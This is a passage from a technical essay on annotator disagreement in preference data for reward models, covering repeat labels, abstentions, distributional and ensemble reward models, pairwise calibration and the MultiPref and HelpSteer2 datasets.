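Saravanan and colleagues proposed a rule that uses the two estimates to choose among three actions. If the estimate of α is above 0.15, developers should query, which means collecting richer feedback or declining to settle the comparison. If only the estimate of τ is above 0.15, they should personalise. If neither is, they should denoise, treating the disagreement as random error.

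The researchers simulated 360 comparisons, 120 for each action (denoise, personalise and query). τ and α were both 0.02 in the denoise cases, while τ was 0.35 in the personalise cases and α was 0.35 in the query cases. All three groups used the same values of μ, so forced labels could not distinguish them. Each comparison received 512 forced labels, plus between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and an equal number of labels with an option to abstain.

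The baseline for forced labels always chose "denoise", so it was right for a third of the comparisons by construction. Adding repeats identified the personalise cases but misclassified query cases as noise. Abstentions identified the query cases but did not separate personalise from denoise. Either addition alone could get at most two thirds of the comparisons right, and reliably recovering all three actions required both.

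The simulated annotators satisfied every assumption of the model, so the test confirms the algebra but does not show whether people behave this way. It also understates how much data the method needs. Even with 64 repeat pairs on one comparison, the estimate of τ has a standard error of about 0.12 in the denoise cases, so roughly one in seven of them would still look like persistent disagreement. The paper's formula requires about 20,000 repeat pairs per comparison to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of sorting all 360 correctly, though this bound is cautious.

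Estimating the average τ over many comparisons takes far fewer labels than estimating τ for each one, because the identity also holds for averages. If developers collected two labels from one annotator and one from another on each of 2,000 pairs, the average τ would have a standard error of about 0.03. That is enough to show whether people persistently disagree about a class of prompts, such as requests for gift advice, but not which pairs divide them.

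### How real annotators depart from the model

The identity for τ assumes that an annotator's second label is a fresh judgment. If people remember their first label and repeat it, they will look more consistent than they are. If the annotators in population 2 copy their earlier label half the time, the rate at which they contradict themselves falls from 49 to 24 per cent, and the identity gives a τ of 0.49. That is close to the 0.56 of population 1, even though everyone in population 2 has the same preference.

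A delay reduces this problem. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study in which annotators rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings were still highly consistent. The design would carry over to preference labels if the order were random on each occasion, which avoids two errors. If the order were always reversed, an undecided annotator who always picks the response on the left would contradict themselves every time, which could even make the estimate of τ negative. If the order stayed the same, that annotator would look perfectly firm.

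Preferences can also change between sessions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, and in only 59 per cent of those where they had first called one response slightly better. Two annotators chosen at random disagree at most half the time on average, so a self-contradiction rate of 32 per cent would imply an average τ of no more than about 0.36. Ten people are too few for a firm estimate, but the result suggests that a good deal of disagreement over close calls comes from people who would not give the same answer again. Under the identity, these reversals would all count as noise, even if some participants had changed their minds for good reasons.

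Some consistent answers may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from three other things that labels can record:

- non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference and answers to complete the task;
- preferences that the annotator constructs on the spot from whatever features stand out;
- artifacts of the way the question was put.

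The paper recommends repeating items across sessions to detect non-attitudes. A constructed preference can pass that test if the same feature stands out both times. For example, an annotator who always chooses the longer response when undecided will never contradict themselves on the necklace answers, and their habit will count towards τ.

Habits like this also undermine the assumption of a fair coin. If an undecided annotator picks A with probability λ, the average label is μ + (2λ − 1)α instead of μ. In a third hypothetical population, 30 per cent firmly prefer A, 30 per cent firmly prefer B, and 40 per cent have no preference but pick A 69 per cent of the time because it is longer. A then receives 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.69, or 57.6 per cent, of the labels, the same as in the other two populations, but μ is zero because the people with a preference are evenly divided. If λ is unknown, forced labels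 do not determine even the average direction.

Even a correct estimate of τ does not show that annotators disagree about values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that stable differences may come from different readings of the task. Zhang and colleagues traced many divergent labels to matters such as format, on which people can disagree consistently without differing morally or politically. Records of how annotators read might help separate differences of opinion from low confidence or careless reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators agreed more when they re-read parts of the responses, while longer and looping reading paths were associated with disagreement.

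### Different populations behind the same proportions

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that even labels on many different comparisons can reveal nothing about the groups behind them when each person gives only one label. Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of features such as length and warmth, and half of the users have the weights β while the other half have −β. The two halves have opposite preferences of equal strength, so every possible pair of responses splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

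Uneven splits have the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) constructs a family of populations with two equally common types. One type chooses A with probability 2/3 + d and the other with probability 2/3 − d, where d can be any number between 0 and 1/3. Every population in the family gives A two thirds of the labels. When d is close to 0, everyone mildly prefers A, and the average margin is about 0.69. When d is 0.3, half of the people choose A 97 per cent of the time, the other half prefer B and choose A only 37 per cent of the time, and the average margin is 1.41.

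Forced labels can therefore hide how strongly people feel as well as how they divide. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90 per cent of people prefer one response by a margin of 0.5, while the other 10 per cent find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The alternative wins by 0.6 on average, but the majority's choice gets 56 per cent of the labels, and an ensemble trained on enough such labels would rank it first. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. Their proof uses populations in which a very small minority has very large margins and everyone else is indifferent. If one person in a hundred prefers A by 100 and the rest do not care, the average margin is 1, but A gets only 50.5 per cent of the labels. Making the minority smaller and its margins proportionally larger brings the labels arbitrarily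 close to 50/50 without changing the average.

Two labels from the same person also let Shirali and colleagues estimate how much margins vary between people. Their formula divides the variance of people's choice probabilities, τ/4, by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average margin. This approximation works best when margins vary little. For population 1 it gives about 2.4, whereas the true variance is 3.84.

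Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking each person to choose the best of three responses. Suppose the responses are long, medium and short, and one camp strongly prefers long answers while the other strongly prefers short ones. If the camps' weights on length are 3 and −3 and the lengths are scored 1, 0 and −1, the medium answer would get about 5 per cent of first choices, compared with 33 per cent if everyone were indifferent. A population that simply disliked medium answers might also choose them 5 per cent of the time, but it would reject them in pairwise comparisons too, whereas the two camps would split evenly.

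Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices identify the full distribution of weights, even with one choice per person. The theorem requires that rewards are linear in known features, that the features vary enough, and that a person's type does not affect which responses they see. Asking each person many two-way questions could also work, but it would take at least as many varied comparisons as the reward model has weights. Each head in Banerjee and colleagues' ensemble has 2,048 weights, so each person would have to make at least 2,048 comparisons. This method also requires the person's probability of choosing each response, which a single label does not provide.

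Three-way choices improved accuracy only modestly in a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues. They simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user make one choice. An algorithm then inferred groups of users and trained a language model for each group. For the two opposed personalities, the best-matching model predicted preferences with 51.5 and 55.0 per cent accuracy when users chose between two options, and 58.4 per cent for both when users chose among three. Models trained with the true groups and plenty of data reached 76.0 and 77.3 per cent. So even though three-way choices make the groups identifiable in principle, a learning algorithm may still recover them poorly.

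### What an ensemble can inherit from its labels

As the two-population example showed, populations whose forced labels have the same distribution produce the same distribution of ensembles. Adding members, enlarging the network or sampling from a better posterior therefore cannot recover τ or α. Members may learn from pretraining text that certain subjects divide people, but the labels cannot confirm this.

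Matching the share of members that rank A first to the share of labels that favour A would not be enough either. Pairwise calibration in effect does this when each person gives one label. In the running example, 57.6 per cent of members would rank A first for both populations, even though 60 per cent of people in population 1 prefer A and everyone in population 2 does.

Developers could instead check an ensemble's splits directly against people's responses. They would randomly sample comparisons on which the members split and others on which they agree, then collect repeat labels and abstentions for both samples. If τ and α were clearly higher where the members split, the splits would contain some information about divided or unsettled preferences, though the developers would still have to ask what those preferences were about. If τ and α were no higher there, the splits would not indicate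 where people's values are open.

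## Human disagreement in preference data and what reward models learn of it

Such a check needs comparisons that several people have judged, and few public preference datasets keep each person's judgment. MultiPref, the source of the necklace answers, is one that does. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field judged each of its 10,461 pairs, from a pool of 227 annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time. This disagreement is easy to miss because the crowdworkers and the experts still ranked the six language models that wrote the responses in the same order.

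Zhang and colleagues studied why people disagree about such pairs and whether reward models capture this disagreement. MultiPref annotators could call a pair a tie or say that they preferred one response slightly or significantly. The researchers also used HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs in which three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Here the researchers treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They counted preferences on a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. Preferences diverged on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. On 11 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2, at least one annotator significantly preferred the first response and at least one significantly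 preferred the second.

Carelessness could produce a figure like 39 per cent. If all annotators preferred the same response in every pair, but each mistakenly picked the other one just under 12 per cent of the time, a group of four would still split on 39 per cent of pairs. To find out whether people had reasons to disagree, the researchers had to read the pairs.

### What people disagree about

They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 random diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each and agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a pair can have several causes. With samples this small, a share of 20 per cent could easily be off by 8 points. The last column, which is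 not part of the researchers' taxonomy, sorts the causes by what people seem to disagree about.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Taste |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Taste, or what the reader already knows |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | What the user meant |
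| Safety | 16% | 0% | Values |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Mostly values |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Mostly values |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | What the model can do |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Facts, or how much an error matters |

Levi counted tastes among the commitments that restrict how a person may evaluate options, so a lasting disagreement over length or format is a minor case of value plurality. Disagreement in the refusal cases is weightier. For example, when a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response lists some and the other says there are none. People who disagree about which response is better may well disagree about how to treat animals.

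Unclear requests cause a different kind of disagreement. One prompt tells the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response is an introduction in the server's voice, and the other is a command line ready for input. Annotators who disagree here may have the same values but different guesses about what the user wanted. Adding annotators would not settle what the user meant, but the user could clarify it in one sentence. Disagreement about how complex a response should be often has a similar cause, since the right level for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat depends on how much physics the reader knows.

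Errors are harder to classify. This category covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, not mistakes by annotators. An annotator may prefer a response containing a false claim because they overlooked the claim, which is a mistake, or because they noticed it but judged something else more important than accuracy.

Moral values therefore explain little of the disagreement in HelpSteer2. They explain more in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. If the members of an ensemble split exactly where HelpSteer2's annotators did, their disagreement would mostly be about length and layout.

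Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error, since factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75 per cent of it. Their evidence is indirect. They could see why a sensible person might prefer either response, but they did not ask the annotators for their reasons or show them the same pair twice. An annotator who chose at random between the necklace answers could have left a label that looks like a preference for brevity. Pairs on which people significantly preferred opposite responses are better evidence, because annotators are less likely to record a strong preference by mistake.

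### Confident scores on divided pairs

Reward models usually learn from the majority's choice alone, so training treats a pair that split annotators three to one the same as a unanimous pair. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such labels under the Bradley-Terry model and tested it on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the model assigned a mean probability of 0.786 to the response it scored higher. The mean was about the same, 0.798, on pairs with diverging preferences. It fell to 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called ties, so the model could distinguish some close comparisons.

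In the experiment, training on every annotator's label still did not help identify the divided pairs by the size of the model's margins. It seemed an obvious remedy because a three-to-one split then pulls the margin towards 1.1 instead of pushing it ever higher. But the model became less decisive about everything, with the mean probability falling from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties.

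One likely reason is that the model sees only the text of a new pair, not how people voted on it. Divided pairs often differ in conspicuous ways, such as length. If longer answers usually won in the training data, a difference in length produces a large margin whether or not people would divide over the pair. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin, which it also does for a tie.

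Pooling the labels can also produce a ranking that most people reject. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. It proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on labels with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

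Suppose 60 per cent of users like the long necklace answer best, then the short one, then a one-word reply. The other 40 per cent like the short answer best, then the one-word reply, then the long answer. The long answer beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. The short answer beats the long one 40 per cent of the time and always beats the one-word reply, so its average is 70 per cent. The model therefore ranks the short answer first, although most users prefer the long one. It would have ranked the long one first if nobody had compared either with the one-word reply. With enough of these labels, every member of an ensemble would rank the short answer first.

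The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs of responses equally often and that the model can assign any score to any response. MultiPref has only about two pairs per prompt, so real reward models probably follow the rule only loosely.

### Judges that mark down clarifying questions

Many developers compare assistants by having a language model judge their responses. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner on 73.8 per cent of the MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1 per cent of those where annotators agreed.

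The researchers then looked at how a judge treats assistants that ask what the user meant. On unclear prompts from a dataset called CocoNot, responses that offered several possible answers scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while those that asked for clarification scored 6.94. The researchers also picked out the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Eight of these were unclear. An assistant asked for clarification in six of the eight and lost in five of those six. In another 21 prompts, some assistants complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time.

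Six cases are very few, and the judge's scores would be partly right if some users prefer a good guess to a question. Still, a developer who used these scores to choose between assistants would tend to choose ones that don't ask, even for prompts that only the user can clarify. As a partial remedy, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proposes fine-tuning judges to predict the distribution of human judgments instead of a single winner.

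### One model with a range of rewards

Reward models can be changed in a similar way. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a single model to output a distribution of possible rewards for each response. In their mean-and-variance version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible rewards. The width is meant to represent hidden context. Unlike disagreement among ensemble members, it need not shrink as the labels accumulate.

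They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The model had no information about which standard applied to which pair. They measured the effect with r², the share of all variation in reward that the responses account for. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness pairs and 0.77 on the harmlessness pairs, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value was a sign of the missing information.

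The widths of the distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an assistant into giving harmful help. The categorical model preferred the harmful response for 32.1 per cent of these prompts when it ranked responses by their average reward. When it ranked them by the bottom 1 per cent of their distributions, the figure fell to 13.4 per cent, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

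The researchers knew the hidden context in this experiment because they had combined two sets of instructions. In ordinary data the hidden context is unknown, and by their definition it includes annotators' noisy and irrational choices as well as their values. A wide distribution therefore shows that something unrecorded affected the labels, but it doesn't show that people's values differ.

Zhang and colleagues improved on this method by also using ties and the strength of each preference. In their model, an annotator calls a tie if the rewards for A and B are within 0.5 of each other, has a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and has a significant preference beyond that. Suppose the average difference in reward is zero, so that forced labels would split evenly whatever the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the difference is 3, about 31 per cent of annotators significantly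 prefer A, the same share significantly prefer B, and 13 per cent call a tie. If it is 0.5, 68 per cent call a tie and almost nobody has a significant preference.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in HelpSteer3, a related dataset, the stronger an annotator's stated preference, the more likely another annotator was to agree with it. But the data could not show whether a strong preference reflected a larger difference in reward or less noise.

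The next table shows how well each model distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For the Bradley-Terry models, a smaller margin counts as more divisive.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
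| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores from 1 to 5 | n/a | 0.648 |

The models that output a distribution do only slightly better than guessing. If the ratings for divided and agreed pairs were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.615 would mean that a threshold low enough to flag half of the divided pairs would also flag about a third of the agreed ones.

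Part of the difficulty may be that a normal curve has only one peak, so it represents two opposed camps as a single group with widely scattered opinions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human judgments often form clusters or opposite poles. It describes a reward model that can produce distributions with several peaks. These multi-peaked distributions appeared more often on examples where people disagreed more strongly.

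In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) used an ensemble of three models, each of which predicts a normal distribution for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. They take the width of the distributions as a measure of variation in human preferences, and disagreement among the models as a measure of uncertainty in the models themselves. An ensemble would need this separation to serve as a set of admissible value functions. But both measures rose when the researchers tested arithmetic problems as an example of unfamiliar material, even though the answers to such problems don't depend on people's values.

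The training data may explain why. Lou and colleagues used HelpSteer2, and *Whose Gold?* notes that its release gives aggregated scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues add that the original release left out the examples with high disagreement. A model trained on one averaged score per response cannot learn how far the annotators differed, only to widen its distribution where the average is hard to predict from the text.

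### Giving the width a scale

Even with every annotator's choice, comparisons don't fully determine the widths of the reward distributions. Suppose A has a mean reward of 2 and B a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The formula predicts that A will get 76 per cent of the labels. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged, so means of 20 and 10, with standard deviations of 10, fit equally well. Since people compare only responses to the same prompt, the multiplier could vary from prompt to prompt. A model might therefore give wide distributions on one prompt and narrow ones on another even though people disagree equally about both. The fixed cut-offs for ties and strong preferences in Zhang and colleagues' model restrict the choice of multiplier, which may be one reason the model did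 better than the version trained on winners alone.

Fang and colleagues' solution is to collect "anchor" labels on single responses as well as comparisons. Each label records whether a response is better than a low standard τ₁ and whether it is better than a high standard τ₂. If a share q₁ of judgments puts it above the low standard and a share q₂ above the high one, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, Φ⁻¹(q₁) and Φ⁻¹(q₂), then

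σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Suppose the low standard is 0 and the high standard is 1. If 84 per cent of people put a response above the low standard and 16 per cent put it above the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.5. If the shares are 60 and 40 per cent, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 2. People agree that the first response is middling but disagree about the second, which many think is good and many think is bad.

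In the experiments, however, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or a prompted language model, not from people. The researchers scored each response with the model and used two thresholds to turn its scores into labels. Each response therefore had a single label, which contains no information about how people would disagree about it. The proof requires anchor labels drawn from the same distribution of human rewards as the comparisons. With model-generated labels, the width may largely reflect how hard the model's scores are to predict.

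The results are consistent with this worry. A reward model trained on MultiPref with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7 per cent for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the vote shares. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, it was slightly less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model, at 58.2 per cent compared with 59.3 per cent. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from imitating a stronger model. To test whether the widths measure disagreement among people, developers would have to collect anchor labels from several people for each response.

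### Whether model uncertainty follows human disagreement

The closest comparison to the ensemble question comes from text classification. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) used tweets, Reddit posts and arguments that annotators had labelled for moral concerns, such as care and fairness, or for human values, such as politeness. They trained five copies of the language model RoBERTa on the majority labels, each from a different random starting point, and averaged their predictions. They also trained a model to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. For both methods, they correlated the entropy of the predictions with the entropy of the human labels.

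| Dataset | Ensemble trained on majority labels | Model trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments (human values) | 0.155 | 0.253 |
| Reddit posts (moral concerns) | 0.291 | 0.407 |
| Tweets (moral concerns) | 0.505 | 0.535 |

The ensemble's uncertainty, measured by entropy, rose where people disagreed, although its training labels did not record the disagreement. This entropy measures total uncertainty, which can be high even when the members agree, so the rise does not clearly support reading ensembles as sets of admissible value functions.

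Some of the correlation also seems to come from texts that are hard for both people and models. Complexity was the strongest textual influence on human disagreement and on model uncertainty. For the arguments, measurable features of the text explained about 3 per cent of the variation in human disagreement but 5 to 16 per cent of that in model uncertainty. People disagreed more about longer arguments, but models trained on majority labels were less uncertain about them.

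Learning from vote shares helped on all three datasets, but on the Reddit posts the trained models stayed uncertain even when people agreed. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a similar pattern. Predicted variance rose with the variance of the human ratings, but the predictions clustered in the middle, so the models had trouble telling moderate from strong disagreement. Models trained to predict the full distribution of ratings often ranked items better than models trained on the variance, which could overfit to noise.

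Results for other tasks are mixed. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that model uncertainty increased with annotator disagreement in content moderation, while *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about emotions in text. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that the label distributions language models produce partly match human disagreement. Overall, a model's uncertainty seems to be a weak guide to where people disagree, though a somewhat better one when the model has learned from that disagreement.

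### Careless annotators and consistent minorities

A model that learns from every label also learns from careless ones. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tries to remove these while keeping the views of minorities. Older methods, such as MACE, assume that each item has one correct label and estimate how often each annotator gives it, so a minority that consistently sees things differently looks incompetent. NUTMEG instead assumes one correct label for each group of annotators. On any item, an annotator either gives their group's label or "spams", meaning they answer by some habit unrelated to the item. The model jointly estimates the group labels and how often each annotator spams. When members of a group agree with one another against the majority, the model treats this as their view, but it gives less weight to an annotator who often disagrees with their own group.

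In a simulation with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels on each of 500 items, NUTMEG's estimates of annotator reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. With five labels per item, NUTMEG recovered the minority's view 92 per cent of the time when the minority made up 30 per cent of annotators, but it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well for a minority of 10 per cent. When the groups rarely disagreed, it overestimated how often they did.

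On real data, Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority or individual labels. The difference was not significant for offensiveness. The researchers think people did disagree about what was offensive, but not along demographic lines.

NUTMEG's main limitation is that it treats any disagreement within a group as spam, so it can preserve a difference in values only if someone has already grouped the annotators by it. If annotators were grouped by gender, age and education, and two in the same group disagreed because one of them likes short replies, NUTMEG would count one of their labels as spam. Grouping annotators by their past choices might work better for preference data, but Ivey and colleagues did not test it.

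### Noise, signal or an end in itself

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the disagreements in MultiPref. *RE-PO* (2025) treats them as a matter of reliability. It estimates how trustworthy each of the 227 annotators is and gives less weight to labels from those who seem unreliable. It rated most annotators as reliable and discounted the labels of a considerable minority. Language models trained with this method did better on AlpacaEval 2. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found sensible reasons for most of the disagreements.

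Some people in the tail may have been careless, and others may have had unusual tastes. The better results on AlpacaEval 2 can't distinguish the two, because the judge is a language model, and if it shares the majority's tastes, it would favor a method that discounts everyone else's. There may also be no clear line between good and bad annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* measured how much annotators' ratings of harm varied within the same theme. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied continuously, with no separate cluster of unreliable people.

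Researchers first treated variation in labels as noise to remove, and later as a signal that could make models more accurate. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that neither approach is enough, and that researchers should preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the plurality of human values. If variation mattered only for accuracy, developers would have no reason to keep a minority's labels once a model scored just as well without them.

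They do not extend this to labels that people gave for invalid reasons, such as a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse, though they acknowledge that these are hard to tell apart from genuine variation in practice. Unclear requests are another exception. If a user explains which kind of database role-play they wanted and the annotators then all agree, the earlier disagreement is no longer needed, and dropping it loses nobody's values. The argument is most convincing for the refusal cases and for lasting differences of taste, where removing the disagreement would mean ignoring someone.

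Most of Xu and colleagues' proposals concern how developers collect the data. They recommend choosing annotators the way survey researchers choose respondents, so that they represent the people who will use the system, and publishing each annotator's labels. They also want developers to collect ratings and written evaluations alongside comparisons. When a system has to reach a single decision, they suggest that it follow courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

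## Reward sets trained to match how people divide

Developers can preserve disagreement among annotators by training a separate reward model on each annotator's labels. Each model learns from one person's judgments, so disagreement within the ensemble comes at least partly from differences between people.

### One predictor for each annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested this on two collections of social media posts. In the Gab Hate Corpus, 18 annotators marked 27,665 posts as hate speech or not, with at least three annotators per post. In GoEmotions, 82 annotators marked about 54,000 Reddit posts for emotions. The study used six of those emotions, including anger and joy, which together with hate speech made seven yes-or-no tasks.

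They compared three designs based on the language model BERT. The first trains a full copy of the network for every annotator, which is slow with 82 annotators. The second trains a single network with one output per annotator. The third also shares one network but gives each annotator a separate final layer. All three can predict how an annotator would label a post that the annotator never saw.

The variance of these predicted labels measures uncertainty, and on all seven tasks it tracked disagreement among the real annotators better than traditional uncertainty estimates did. The majority vote of the predictions was also at least as accurate as a model trained on majority labels. Davani and colleagues point out that majority labels can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. The same phrase gets opposite labels if most of the people who saw one post containing it find it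 offensive and most of those who saw another do not.

The method needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each, whereas MultiPref has only about 184 labels per annotator. Predictors trained on so few labels would differ partly because of estimation noise.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reduces the number of labels needed by fitting a small number of shared reward functions. Each annotator's own function is a weighted average of the shared ones, so a few weights describe each annotator. If every shared function ranks response A above response B, every annotator's function does too. But annotators can all rank A first even when the shared functions disagree. For example, when two shared functions give A margins of 1 and −1 over B, all annotators would rank A first if each put at least 60 per cent of their weight on the first function.

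### Pairwise calibration

Many datasets do not record who gave which label. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need only the share of annotators who preferred each response. Let p* be the share of people who prefer A to B, and let an ensemble have k reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1. The ensemble's own share is

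p̂ = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if member j scores A higher and as 0 otherwise. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses that the original language model would write. If 60 per cent of people prefer the long necklace answer, members with 60 per cent of the weight should score it higher. The number of members on each side of a comparison, which has no meaning in the multi-utility theorem, now stands for a number of people.

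Calibration depends only on the sign of each member's margin between two responses, so a calibrated ensemble need not lead to calibrated behaviour. Halpern and colleagues propose fine-tuning a separate language model on each member's rewards. Suppose 60 per cent of members favour response A by 0.5 and the rest favour response B by 0.5. If the two responses were equally likely at first and the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 1, each language model would write its preferred response only 62 per cent of the time that it wrote either. Together they would write A 52 per cent of the time. That share approaches 60 per cent as the penalty shrinks.

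### Small calibrated sets exist but are hard to find

A set with one reward function per person would be perfectly calibrated. But nobody observes those functions, and the set would be as large as the population.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is hard even with one prompt, m possible responses and exact knowledge of every p*. A perfectly calibrated set with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members always exists, which is 46 members for ten responses. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one in time polynomial in m.

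Calibrated sets are hard to find because the shares of people who prefer one option to another have to be consistent across pairs. Suppose somebody reports that 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, 80 per cent prefer B to C, and 80 per cent prefer C to A. No population of consistent people could produce these shares, which add up to 240 per cent, because a single ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences and the total can therefore be at most 200 per cent. An efficient method for finding calibrated sets would also reveal which tables of shares are possible, and that would solve the NP-hard problem of ordering items so that as few as possible of the given arrows between them point backwards.

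Approximate calibration takes far fewer members. If we pick k people at random and give each one's reward function weight 1/k, the ensemble's share on a pair with share p* has variance p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected squared error, averaged over all pairs, is therefore also at most 1/(4k), so at least one set of k people has an average squared error within that bound. About 1/(4ε) members are then enough to keep the average squared error within any chosen ε, regardless of how many people or prompts there are.

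For eight members, the bound is 1/32, or a typical miss of 18 percentage points. Reducing the miss to 5 points under the bound takes 100 members. The proof shows only that a good set exists, because it uses the people's own reward functions, which developers do not have.

Another theorem limits how far calibration on the training data can differ from calibration on new pairs. The limit shrinks slowly as the number of labelled pairs grows. For eight linear heads with 2,048 weights each, the size Banerjee and colleagues used, bringing the limit's main term below 0.05 would take more than 20 billion pairs. In practice, developers have to measure calibration on held-out data.

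### Fitting each member to what the others miss

Halpern and colleagues build their ensembles one member at a time. The first reward model learns to predict the vote shares, not the majority's choice. Each later model learns from the residual, p − p̂, where p is the observed share and p̂ is the share the existing members produce. After adding a member, the method recalculates all the weights.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer the long necklace answer and the first member ranks it higher. The ensemble's share is then 100 per cent, so the residual is −0.4. The method fits the logistic function of the new member's margin to this residual, but that function cannot be negative, so the target depends on which answer comes first in the data. If the pair appears in both orders, the best compromise is a probability of 0.1 for the long answer, and the second member learns to rank the short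 answer well ahead. If 95 per cent had preferred the long answer, the compromise would be 0.45, close to indifference. The method therefore pushes the second member to contradict the first most strongly where people are evenly divided.

The researchers trained eight members on each of four datasets. All members started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B checkpoint, so they may share its errors. The table shows the average share of votes that went to the majority's choice. The last column shows the average rank correlation between pairs of members, calculated from the researchers' pairwise figures. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and random rankings would average 0.

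| Dataset | Votes per pair | Average majority share | Average correlation between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 people | 63% | 0.15 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 people | 74% | 0.20 |
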